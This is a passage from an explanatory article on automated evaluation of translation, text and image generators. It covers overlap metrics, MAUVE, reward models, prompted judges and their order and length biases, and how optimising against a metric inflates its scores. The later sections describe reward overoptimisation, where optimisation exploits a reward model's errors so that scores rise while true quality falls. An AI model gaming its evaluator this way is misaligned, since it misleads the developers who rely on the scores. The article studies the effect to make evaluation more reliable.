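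COMET-22's thresholds were more consistent, at 0.017 to 0.021 on its own scale across the three pairs in 2024 and 0.017 in 2025. This makes the size of a COMET gap easier to interpret, but BLEU ranked systems correctly more often in 2025.

A statistically significant BLEU gap may also be too small to matter to readers. In 2025, a gap of 0.87 points was 80% likely to be significant when the organisers resampled the test passages. A gain of 1.5 points would therefore usually be statistically significant, but it is well below the 3.0 points needed to expect a significant difference in human scores.

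### MAUVE compares collections of texts

MAUVE is the text metric most similar to the Fréchet distances, and it works like the MAUVE Audio Divergence for music. It uses a language model's embeddings to sort human and generated texts into clusters, then compares how the two sets are distributed among the clusters.

Let P be the shares of human texts in each cluster and Q the shares of generated texts. For each value of λ between 0 and 1, the program calculates a mixture, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and plots the point:

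x = exp(−5 × KL(Q‖R)), y = exp(−5 × KL(P‖R))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of shares are identical and grows as they become more different. The 5 is a conventional scaling factor. MAUVE is the area under the resulting curve, and it ranges from near 0 when the two sets of texts have no clusters in common to 1 when their shares are identical. The x value falls when a model writes texts unlike those people write, and the y value falls when the model fails to produce kinds of text that people write.

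Suppose half the human texts are news reports and half are stories, but the model writes only news reports. If the program puts each type in its own cluster, MAUVE is about 0.28. The score would be the same whether the model's reports were accurate or full of invented facts, as long as they fell in the same cluster as the human reports.

Like FID, MAUVE doesn't use prompts and can't grade a single output. It assigns each text to a cluster, and all texts in a cluster affect the score in the same way. It is better suited to measuring whether a model's stories, taken together, cover the same range as people's.

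### Why one reference isn't enough

Different wordings can change BLEU a lot even when the meaning stays the same. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) measured this with deliberate paraphrases from WMT's 2019 data. BLEU fluctuated by 7.7 points among sentences with the same meaning, and the gap between these and unrelated sentences was only 16.5 points, or 2.1 times the fluctuation. The ratio was somewhat better, at 3.1, when independent translators wrote the different wordings.

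Embeddings can handle some rewording, but good answers to open-ended requests can also differ in meaning. Two translations of a sentence should express the same facts, while two excellent bakery names or plans for a weekend in Rome can have almost nothing in common. Even an explanation with four fixed points could have 15,000 versions if each point had five possible wordings and the points could come in any order, far more than any set of references could include.

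Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues tested similarity metrics on such answers in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (July 2026). They recruited 47 participants and wrote 62 questions on subjects including mathematics, coding, safety and professional knowledge. Each participant put every question to ten language models, then rated each answer's faithfulness to an expert-approved reference from 1 to 5, without seeing which model had written it. This produced 29,140 ratings.

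Automated similarity scores explained only 1.8% of the variance in these ratings (r = 0.13), and the correlation was in the wrong direction, with more similar answers rated slightly less faithful. Participants rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 as 33.5 percentage points closer to the references than GPT-5.2, but the two models differed by only 1.2 points in automated similarity. Aledhari and colleagues also trained several statistical models to predict the ratings from measures of meaning, shared words, length, grammar and sentiment. All of them did worse than guessing the average rating for every answer.

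This failure is striking because participants were judging closeness to the reference, which similarity metrics are supposed to measure. But the human ratings may be unreliable. Eight of the ten models, including GPT-5.2, averaged only 1.8 to 1.9 out of 5, and did almost as badly in mathematics as in open conversation. On the study's scale, a 2 means that an answer fails to capture the substance of the reference, which seems implausibly harsh for such capable models. Participants had also collected the answers themselves, so they may have recognised some models even though the names were hidden.

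The study is therefore good evidence that simple similarity scores can miss differences that people report, but the 1.8% figure may not hold elsewhere and doesn't apply to metrics trained on human ratings. For open-ended text, researchers now mostly use reward models and prompted judges, which don't need a reference text.

### Where simple metrics still work

Overlap metrics are more useful when a task allows little variation in wording. *LocQE* (2026) tested metrics on English–German localisation, the translation of material such as software for a particular market, using 984 human annotations of translations of 317 source passages. Overlap metrics agreed with the human raters substantially better than in earlier work, while neural metrics did about as well as before. One likely reason is that localisation often requires fixed terms and standard phrases, which leaves fewer acceptable translations.

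Simple metrics also suit regression tests, in which a developer checks that a software change hasn't broken a working model. If BLEU falls from 35 to 12 after an update, the model may be cutting off its output or writing in the wrong language. A metric doesn't have to agree closely with human judgment to detect problems like these. The test also takes little enough computation to run after every change.

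Overlap metrics can also help with languages that have no trained metric, because they don't need human ratings. Trained metrics can be unreliable on languages missing from their training data. In the 2025 competition, Lavie and colleagues tested how well evaluators could detect disastrous translations, which people had scored below 10 out of 100. They used F1, which combines the share of disastrous translations found with the share of flagged translations that were disastrous. For English–Bhojpuri, where some systems had produced a mixture of languages, F1 was 39% for BLEU and 30% for COMET-22. The best automated evaluator, which was trained, reached 67%, and a second human annotator reached 78%.

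Overlap metrics still need a reference translation, which can be hard to get for the same languages. English–Maasai had no reference ready when the 2025 evaluation began, so BLEU and chrF couldn't score it.

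## How well do learned reward models and prompted judges predict what people prefer?

Fréchet distances, CLIPScore and overlap metrics measure how closely outputs match a reference or a prompt. Reward models and prompted judges are instead used to predict which output people would choose. The best reward models agree with human choices about as often as people agree with one another, at least on data similar to their training data. They are much less accurate on close comparisons between newer generators, where large prompted judges are now the most accurate.

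### Turning choices into scores

To build a reward model, developers show people two outputs for the same prompt and record which one they choose. They then train a network to give each output a score, r, so that the gap between two scores predicts the choice. The usual formula, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, is:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 0.2 means 55%, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 3 means 95%.

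Training adjusts the network to reduce the average log loss, which for each pair is:

loss = −log P(people prefer the chosen output to the rejected one)

Suppose A scores one point more than B. The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the rater chose A and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if the rater chose B. If 73 of 100 raters chose A, the average loss is 0.58. A gap of 0.2 would give 0.65, and an overconfident gap of 3 would give 0.86. The average loss is lowest when the score gap matches the split among raters.

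Jiang and colleagues use the same formula to rank whole models in GenAI Arena, on a scale where a gap of 1 equals about 174 Elo points. Unlike an arena, which needs votes on every model it ranks, a reward model can score an output that nobody has rated.

The scores have no fixed zero. Adding five points to the score of every output for one prompt would not change the gaps between those scores, so the loss would stay the same. A landscape that scores 10 therefore isn't necessarily better than a portrait that scores 8, and a fair comparison of two generators has to use the same prompts for both.

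HPSv3, the reward model by Ma and colleagues, also estimates uncertainty by giving each output a mean score and a standard deviation, then averaging the formula over the possible scores. If two means are one point apart but each score has a standard deviation of 1.5, the predicted probability falls from 73% to about 64%. In their tests, this change raised accuracy only from 76.3% to 76.9%. Replacing CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a larger vision-language model, made far more difference, since the CLIP version reached only 63.5%.

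### Reward models for images and video

In *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) built an early reward model for images, the Human Preference Score (HPS). They took 25,205 choices by 2,659 users from the chat history of a Discord channel, where people typed a prompt for Stable Diffusion, received up to four images and picked one to refine. They trained CLIP further on most of these choices, moving each prompt's embedding closer to the chosen image and away from the others.

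On 5,000 held-out choices, HPS picked the user's favourite image 43.5% of the time, compared with 33% for CLIP and 26% for guessing. People who tried the same task scored only 42.0%, perhaps because they hadn't written the prompts and didn't know what the users had in mind. In a separate test on pairs of images from Stable Diffusion and DALL·E, HPS agreed with people 61.5% of the time, and people agreed with one another 63.5% of the time.

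Later developers collected much more data. The table gives each model's accuracy on test data from its own collection, mostly as measured by Ma and colleagues, who list no human agreement figure for ImageReward's data or Pick-a-Pic:

| Reward model | Human choices in its dataset | Accuracy on its own test set | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 25,205 (mostly one of four) | 43.5% | 42.0% |
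| ImageReward | 137,000 | 65.1% | Not listed |
| PickScore | 584,000 | 70.5% | Not listed |
| HPSv2 | 798,000 | 83.3% | 59.9% |
| HPSv3 | 1.17 million | 76.9% | 76.5% |

HPSv2's accuracy can exceed its raters' agreement because about ten people judged each pair, which makes their combined verdict less noisy. The accuracy figures can't show which model is best because the test sets differ in difficulty. PickScore's accuracy fell from 70.5% on its own data to 61.6% on ImageReward's, and HPSv2's fell from 83.3% on its own data to 63.8% on PickScore's.

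Some test sets barely measure whether an evaluator understands the prompt. On HPSv2's data, an aesthetic score predictor that is not given the prompt was right 76.8% of the time, compared with 74.0% for ImageReward. A reward model could therefore do well there mainly by recognising attractive pictures.

HPSv3 had the highest accuracy on three of the four test sets and the second highest on the other. Ma and colleagues trained it on 1.5 million pairs, more than their own dataset contains, so some may have come from the older collections. They also used the metrics to rank 11 generators. HPSv3's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking, compared with 0.87 for HPSv2, 0.81 for PickScore, 0.77 for ImageReward and 0.30 for CLIP. One of the generators, Stable Diffusion 2.0, was far behind the others and therefore easy to rank.

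Newer reward models use more recent images. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes one based on about five million votes from the Arena leaderboard, covering more than 100 image models between April 2025 and June 2026. Its developers randomly changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images, which should make the scores depend less on these details. They warn that a preference score doesn't explicitly measure prompt adherence, so they add separate checks for missing and unwanted content. *DiT-Reward* (2026) predicts preferences from an image generator's internal representations.

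Evidence on video is thinner. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Omni-Reward* that most reward models focus on text and images and offer limited support for video and audio. One benchmark they review, VideoGen-RewardBench, tests predictions of visual quality, motion quality and prompt adherence. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes UnifiedReward-2.0, which learned from human judgments of images and of videos made from a starting image and returns a single score.

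### How prompted judges reach a verdict

A prompted judge can work without training on human choices, but its verdict depends on its instructions. An instruction such as "choose the better image" leaves the criteria up to the judge, while a rubric lists them and defines each grade.

In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to write a new rubric for every prompt. The judge chooses the criteria and gives them weights that add up to 1. It then scores two images from 0 to 4 on each criterion and compares the weighted totals. Here is an invented example for the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue sphere, in watercolour":

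| Criterion | Weight | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and colours | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Position | 0.3 | 1 | 4 |
| Watercolour style | 0.2 | 4 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 3.1 | 3.3 |

Image B wins. If the weights for position and style were swapped, image A would win 3.4 to 3.2 with the same scores. The rubric shows why image B won, but someone still has to decide whether the weights are right.

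Judges can compare two outputs directly or grade each one separately, but separate grades often produce ties. *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces results from MJ-Bench, an older test of image evaluators. When choosing the safer of two images, GPT-4o was right in 35.3% of pairs if ties counted as errors and 100% if ties were excluded. It apparently gave both images the same grade in almost two-thirds of pairs and chose correctly in the rest, which readers couldn't tell from a single accuracy figure.

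### Order, length and style

A judge may favour whichever output it sees first. Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) corrected for this in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, a large test of evaluators, by showing judges every pair in both orders and counting both answers. A judge that always chose the first output would then be right exactly half the time. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) used the same correction on 365 pairs of images.

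Asking a judge the same question repeatedly helps much less. When Hu and colleagues took a majority vote over nine answers from the same judge, accuracy rose by only about one percentage point for the GPT and Gemini models they tested and not at all for the Qwen models. Most of the errors evidently recurred across the repeated answers, so voting couldn't remove them.

Long or heavily formatted answers can also sway a judge. One correction adds the difference in length to the preference formula:

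P(the judge prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + b × (length of A − length of B))))

The program estimates b from many comparisons and then sets the length term to zero. If A leads by 1.0 and 0.6 of that comes from being longer, the correction lowers its predicted win rate from 73% to 60%. The same method works for headings or bold text, but any adjustment for style can also remove some real quality.

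Images can have a similar effect. Hu and colleagues asked judges to compare solutions to visual reasoning problems, some with images and some with text alone. GPT-5 was right 88.2% of the time when only the better solution contained images, but 38.9% of the time when only the worse one did, so it usually chose the worse solution in the second case. Gemini 3 Pro had the same bias, but the difference was only 17.9 percentage points.

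### What independent tests found

The main part of *Multimodal RewardBench 2* has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks. For images, the outputs came from generators such as GPT-image-1, Imagen 4 and FLUX, and three professional annotators judged every pair. The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with their majority on text-to-image pairs, where guessing would give about 50%:

| Evaluator | Type | Accuracy |
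|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Prompted judge | 74.4% |
| GPT-5 | Prompted judge | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Prompted judge | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 60.3% |
| HPSv3 | Reward model | 60.2% |
| UnifiedReward | Reward model | 59.8% |
| PickScore | Reward model | 58.6% |
| VQAScore | Question about the image | 58.3% |
| HPSv2 | Reward model | 54.7% |
| ImageReward | Reward model | 54.0% |
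| CLIPScore | Embedding similarity | 51.0% |

With 1,000 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about three points. The difference between HPSv3 and PickScore is therefore too small to rank them, but both scored well below the best judges, and CLIPScore did no better than guessing.

People agreed with one another on 95.3% of these image pairs, but this overstates how predictable human preferences are, because Hu and colleagues had removed pairs on which the annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear preference. They kept about half of the pairs they had collected. On unfiltered pairs, agreement would be lower, and so would the best accuracy any evaluator could reach.

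Hu and colleagues had also removed easy pairs before asking the annotators. They had a panel of nine judges compare every pair in both orders, and discarded any pair on which at least 90% of the answers matched. This made the test harder than everyday use. It may also have lowered the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-4o, which were on the panel, since the discarded pairs probably included many that they had judged correctly. Neither Gemini 3 Pro nor the reward models were on the panel, so the filter doesn't explain why the reward models did so badly. Google and OpenAI models were among both the judges and the generators, so a preference for a judge's own model family could have affected the results too.

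Judges had particular difficulty comparing two images from the same generator. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 70.4% of these pairs, compared with 79.7% when the images came from different generators. A developer who uses a judge to pick the best of several images from one model should expect the lower figure. Accuracy also varied with the type of prompt. The supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) reports that judges agreed with people only 47% to 66% of the time on prompts from WISE, a benchmark of image models' ability to use world knowledge.

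Smaller specialised judges have since caught up with some of the larger ones. The 9-billion-parameter version of RubricRM scored 72.0% on the same image pairs in August 2026, slightly above GPT-5. *RationalRewards* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model that reasons before scoring beat every open, score-only reward model in the paper's tests and came close to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

For text, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested more than 100 evaluators on 1,865 prompts. In most categories, an evaluator has to find the one good answer among four, so guessing would score 25%. The table compares the best reward model with the best general-purpose judge:

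| Category | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B reward model) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (prompted judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 |

Gemini was much better at mathematics, probably because it could work through a problem before choosing. The small reward model was better at detecting when an answer went off topic.

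The "ties" category covers questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Suppose a reward model scores "red" 3.0, "green" 1.0 and "brown" 0.5. Both correct answers score higher than the wrong one, but the formula implies that people would prefer "red" to "green" 88% of the time and "green" to "brown" only 62% of the time. Malik and colleagues penalise such results because the gap between two correct answers should be smaller than the gap between a correct answer and a wrong one.

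RewardBench 2 mostly measures whether evaluators recognise correct answers, not whether they share people's tastes. Programs checked whether answers followed precise instructions, and two language models had to agree on the factuality labels. Skywork's average score of 84.1 therefore doesn't mean that its model matches human preferences 84% of the time. Translation tests agreement with people more directly because experts score the outputs. Prompted judges led there in 2026.

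A benchmark of evaluators can become outdated. In 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to give worse results when developers used them for training. The leading models score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2, which leaves more room to tell them apart. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlated well with how useful a reward model was for picking the best of several answers.

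### Do evaluators trained on old images judge new ones well?

Reward models may become less accurate on images from newer generators. Hu and colleagues offer this as one plausible explanation for the poor results of ImageReward and HPSv2 on recent images, since several of the models learned from images of the Stable Diffusion 2.1 era. But the image pairs in their test were also unusually difficult, and the oldest reward models use the weakest networks, so the test can't isolate the effect of age.

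Ma and colleagues' results are stronger evidence. HPSv2 picked the image people preferred in 83.3% of pairs from its own dataset but 65.3% of pairs from HPSv3's, which adds newer generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3. People agreed with one another more often in the newer dataset, so noisier human choices can't explain the drop. That dataset also adds high-quality photographs, which may explain part of it.

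*HPSv3++* (2026), a successor to HPSv3, argues that the earlier model underrates good images from newer generators and sometimes gives high scores to poor ones. The paper adds human comparisons of images from Qwen-Image, with separate choices for aesthetic quality and prompt adherence. Accuracy rose from 76.9% to 86.7% on HPSv3's test set and from 70.8% to 76.3% on GenAI-Bench, a collection of arena votes.

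The new data may not explain all of the improvement. HPSv3++ also uses a newer vision-language model, and it estimates from each image how capable the image's generator is. HPSv3's test set includes comparisons between different generators, so recognising the stronger generator could help predict which image people prefer, even without comparing the two images in detail. Recognising the generator would be less useful to a developer comparing images from one model.

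On the new Qwen-Image pairs, where both images come from the same generator, HPSv3++ scored 79.1% for aesthetic quality and 88.1% for prompt adherence. Those figures are probably too high, because the developers discarded human choices when HPSv3 and a prompted Qwen judge both disagreed with them. This removed about 29% of the aesthetic pairs and 34% of the adherence pairs. The paper describes the discarded choices as obvious errors. Some probably were, but in others people may have noticed something that both evaluators missed.

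In *ELIQ*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid outdated human labels by constructing comparisons automatically. They generated 1,200 images with three recent models, then made worse alternatives by adding noise, compressing the images, using early versions of Stable Diffusion or attaching the wrong prompt. Developers can repeat the process whenever better generators appear. The comparisons teach an evaluator to recognise known faults, but they can't show which of two good images people would prefer.

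### Whose taste does a reward model learn?

Every reward model reflects the people whose choices it was trained on. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their model, HPS, represents a small portion of the world's population, mainly active members of one Discord community. Many were experienced users who wrote prompts in a style unlike ordinary language. The dataset doesn't record the users' age, gender or nationality, so nobody can check how well HPS works for different groups.

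HPSv3 relies on more selectively collected data. Before rating images, annotators had to match professional artists' verdicts on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. This probably excluded careless raters, but it also excluded conscientious people with different tastes. Some of the 76.5% agreement in the dataset may therefore come from choosing raters who already agreed. The dataset also includes choices by Midjourney users, and Ma and colleagues used an automated aesthetic score to select its photographs.

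Overall accuracy can hide how poorly a reward model predicts a minority's preferences. Suppose 70% of raters choose the more vivid of two pictures 90% of the time, while the other 30% choose the more muted one 90% of the time. Vivid pictures win 66% of all choices, so a reward model would learn to score them higher. If it always picked the vivid picture, it would match 90% of the first group's choices but only 10% of the second group's. More data from the same mixture of people wouldn't fix this.

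Mannering and colleagues' findings on attractive faces are direct evidence of aesthetic bias. Ma and colleagues used PickScore to choose images over several rounds of refinement and noticed that the results became oversaturated, but they based this on looking at examples and did not measure it.

Cultural bias is plausible but has been tested much less for images. Studies of text have found that model rankings can differ by raters' age and nationality, and a reward model trained on one group's choices could reflect that group's preferences in its scores. A good test would ask people in several countries to judge the same images and report the evaluator's accuracy for each group. Jin and colleagues propose giving an evaluator a written description of what a particular user wants, and their benchmark tests this across nine tasks. This could help with preferences that people can put into words,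 but many people find it hard to explain why they like a picture.

### Building an evaluator from about 80 ratings

A developer with an unusual product may have few ratings and no suitable reward model. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a way to build an evaluator for such cases:

1. A language model proposes criteria for the task and turns them into 17 prompted judges.
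2. A search program combines these with a library of 48 existing metrics and selects the 30 that seem most relevant.
3. A regression compares their scores with the human ratings and keeps the best five.
4. The program writes a report that lists each metric and its weight.

The regression puts all the metrics on the same scale, then weights each one in proportion to its correlation with the human ratings. If three metrics have correlations of 0.4, 0.3 and 0, their weights are 0.8, 0.6 and 0. An output that is one standard deviation above average on the first metric and half a standard deviation below average on the second scores 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The method suits small datasets in which many metrics measure nearly the same thing.

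Ryan and colleagues compared AutoMetrics with a single prompted judge that received the original instructions for human raters. The table gives Kendall correlations with human feedback when both methods used the language model Qwen3-32B:

| Task | AutoMetrics | Single judge | Best existing metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.316 | 0.294 | 0.246 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.342 | 0.334 | 0.327 |
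| Product descriptions | 0.382 | 0.272 | 0.193 |
| Code suggestions | 0.145 | 0.025 | 0.138 |
| Travel plans | 0.365 | 0.276 | 0.074 |

With Qwen, AutoMetrics did best on every task, but its lead was often small. Its highest correlation, 0.382, would mean ordering only about 69% of pairs correctly if there were no ties. With GPT-4o-mini, its correlation on travel plans was −0.034, compared with 0.199 for the single judge. That task had only 37 training examples, and the results varied widely between runs.

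On the three larger datasets, accuracy stopped improving after about 80 ratings. With fewer ratings, the regression can select a metric that matches them only by chance. Ryan and colleagues therefore recommend that people inspect the chosen metrics, and the program prints a warning when the metrics' correlation with the ratings isn't statistically significant. A developer also has to repeat the process after switching language models, because metrics built with one model worked less well with another.

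### The arguments for and against

Learned evaluators can respond to differences that older metrics miss. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference in FID or Inception Score between images that users had chosen and ones they had rejected. Evaluators trained on preferences also did better than those built from the same starting network without that training. On *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, PickScore beat CLIPScore by 7.6 points, and UnifiedReward beat an untrained judge of the same size by 9.4 points.

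A metric that tracks people's choices can still miss things that matter, because people may not consider them when choosing. On MJ-Bench's safety pairs, with ties excluded, PickScore chose the safer image 42.2% of the time, HPSv2.1 41.3% and ImageReward 38.7%. All three did worse than guessing, even though ImageReward's annotators had been told to consider harmlessness. A developer who cares about safety needs a separate evaluator for it.

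Reward models also need little enough compute to score many candidates, which can lead to better images. Ma and colleagues ran their refinement process with different reward models and asked people to compare the results for 100 prompts. People preferred the images chosen with HPSv3 to those chosen with ImageReward 87% of the time. The study was small and run by HPSv3's developers, but it used human judgments rather than another automated score.

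Critics object that a single score doesn't show why an output received it. Rubrics and written explanations partly address this, since a developer can read them and spot a bad criterion. But an explanation may not describe why the raters chose as they did. To create RubricRM's training examples, Kan and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the human choice in advance and asked it for a rubric and scores. They discarded any example whose scores favored the other image. The resulting explanations are consistent with the choices, but the raters may have had different reasons.

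An outdated evaluator is easier to fix, because developers can retrain a reward model or switch to a newer judge. But the new scores are then not directly comparable with earlier results. If a generator scores higher under the new evaluator, its images may be better, or the evaluator may give higher scores to the same images. Developers can separate the two effects by saving the old outputs and rescoring them with the new evaluator.

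## What happens to a metric's verdict when the same metric shaped the model?

Researchers usually check a metric by comparing its scores with human judgments of outputs that the metric didn't help produce. Developers then use the same metric to choose outputs, filter training data or train new models. Its scores for those models tend to be too high, because the process favours outputs that the metric overrates as well as good ones.

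Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this metric interference, which they define as using the same metric, or a related one, both to build a model and to evaluate it. Normally, a metric M scores a model's output h(x) for an input x, sometimes with a reference r:

score = M(x, h(x), r)

Under interference, the output also depends on a metric M′, which is either M itself or a relative of it:

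score = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

When M′ and M are the same, the score becomes partly a function of the metric itself.

### How a metric gets into a model

Interference is direct when a metric is used to choose among finished outputs. For example, a translation program can write 20 versions of a sentence and keep the one with the highest score. Interference is indirect when the metric changes what the model learns. Developers can train a model to raise the score, as Lafite's developers did with CLIP, or use the score to choose training examples.

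Pombal and colleagues tested data filtering by training a small language model, Gemma-2B, to translate. From a pool of 10 million examples, they took 80,000 at random or the 80,000 that one of three metrics scored highest. These are the results for English–Chinese:

| How the training data was chosen | COMETKiwi (higher is better) | xCOMET (higher is better) | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
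| At random | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| By COMETKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| By xCOMET | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| By MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

Each metric gave its best score to the model trained on data selected using that metric. All three scored filtering above random selection, and so did BLEU, which was not used for filtering. The improvement is therefore probably real, but the table can't show which filter is best.

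Evaluating with a different metric doesn't always remove the problem. Many translation metrics are trained on the same human ratings and use similar networks, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Two prompted judges built by the same company can share mistakes for similar reasons.

### Why choosing the best of 20 inflates the score

Suppose a model writes 20 outputs for a prompt, and their true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The metric's score is the true quality plus a random error, which also has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to quality. The developer keeps the output with the highest score.

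The scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen output scores on average 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.64 above the mean. Quality and error vary equally, so only half of this gain, 1.32, is true quality, and the other half is error in the output's favour.

A second metric will also overstate the gain if it shares some of the first one's errors. If the two metrics' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second includes half of the first's favourable error and shows a gain of 1.32 + 0.66 = 1.98. Only a metric with unrelated errors would show a gain of 1.32 on average.

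| Outputs to choose from | Gain on the metric used to choose | Gain on the related metric | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.64 | 1.23 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 2.64 | 1.98 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 2.66 | 1.77 |

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose a rival model's ordinary outputs are 1.5 better than the first model's. The rival's outputs are then also better than the first model's chosen outputs, which gained only 1.32. But the two metrics would measure that gain as 2.64 and 1.98, against 1.5 for the rival, so both would rank the chosen outputs higher.

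The metric in this example is fairly accurate and would order 75% of pairs correctly. By contrast, *In the Blind* reports that three translation metrics matched human preferences on 56–58% of translation pairs from the 2025 WMT competition. If random error in the metric caused all of that disagreement, 57% accuracy would mean that only about 5% of the metric's gain was real. The true share is probably higher, because human ratings of single passages are noisy too.

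### When true quality falls

In the example above, true quality keeps rising as the developer chooses from more outputs, but it can fall if some bad outputs get very high scores. Suppose one output in 100 has a glitch that lowers its true quality by 3 but raises its score by 6. With ten outputs, usually none has the glitch, and true quality still rises by about 0.7 on average. With 100 outputs, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the glitch, and if so, one that does is nearly always chosen. On average, choosing from 100 outputs raises the score by more than 5 but lowers true quality by about 1.

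Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices. When they optimised a language model for a smaller model's score, that score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell. For choosing the best of several outputs, the large model's score followed this curve:

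gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the chosen outputs and the original model's outputs, so it measures how far optimisation has moved the outputs from the original model's. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve to the data. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and disappears at d = α/β. A developer who sees only the smaller model's score can't tell when the outputs have passed the peak.

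Image models can follow a similar course. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained an image generator to raise only its CLIP score and tracked three other scores. ICT, like CLIP, measures how well an image matches its prompt, while HPS and HP predict human preference. The table gives the change from the original generator:

| Training steps | CLIP | ICT | HPS | HP |
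|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | +0.26% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | +4.45% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | +6.16% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

A developer who checked the CLIP result with ICT would have seen an improvement at every stage after the first 100 steps, but HPS and HP suggest that people would have liked the images less. HPS and HP are also automated predictions, but in the researchers' tests they matched human choices more often (73% for HPS and 88% for HP) than CLIP did (60%).

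Ba and colleagues blame part of the problem on training towards the same high target score for every prompt. Some prompts allow much higher scores than others. Once an image has reached the highest score its prompt legitimately allows, the generator can get closer to the target only by exploiting the reward model's errors.

### Choosing translations by their score

Minimum Bayes risk decoding is a common way to choose among translations. The program generates many candidates, treats the candidates as if they were reference translations and uses a metric to compare each one with them. It keeps the candidate with the highest average score. Pombal and colleagues applied this to 20 candidates from Tower-v2-7B, a translation model, and compared the results with the model's ordinary output. These are the English–Chinese scores:

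| How the translation was chosen | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 |
| By COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 |
| By BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 |
| By chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 86.76 |

Choosing translations by COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points but lowered chrF by 3.48. According to an earlier study that Pombal and colleagues cite, people normally prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time when the COMET gain is this large. That figure doesn't apply when COMET has chosen the translations. The fall in chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse, since chrF penalises good rewording.

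COMET and chrF still moved in the same direction on about 63% of sentences. The overall disagreement came from roughly a third of the sentences, which COMET scored higher and chrF scored lower. An average over the whole test set does not show this split.

Pombal and colleagues compared COMET with human ratings on English–Chinese translations from the 2024 WMT competition. Some of the translations came from a larger Tower model that had used COMET to choose its output. COMET gave this model a larger lead over other systems than its human ratings justified. The scores for GPT-4, which hadn't used COMET, didn't show the same distortion.

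Optimizing for one metric also raises related metrics, usually by less. In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) selected from 256 candidate English–German translations. Selecting by COMET raised COMET by 8.0 points, the related COMETKiwi by 4.9 and BLEURT by 3.3, but lowered BLEU by 0.5. Selecting by BLEURT raised BLEURT by 7.4 points and COMET by only 2.0. Better translations could raise several metrics, but they wouldn't explain why COMET and BLEURT each rose so much more when used for selection than when the other was used.

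Prompted judges have the same problem. When Pombal and colleagues used the judge Prometheus 2 to choose Chinese–English translations, the average grade it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06. COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99, while the score from another language-model evaluator, InstructScore, barely changed.

Researchers still report gains measured by related metrics. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, used COMETKiwi to choose among translations by GPT-4o mini and measured the benefit with COMET and MetricX. Their comparison of two ways of generating candidates is fairly reliable, because COMETKiwi chose the final translation both times. But they probably overestimate how much better the chosen translations are than unselected ones.

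### The 2025 translation ranking

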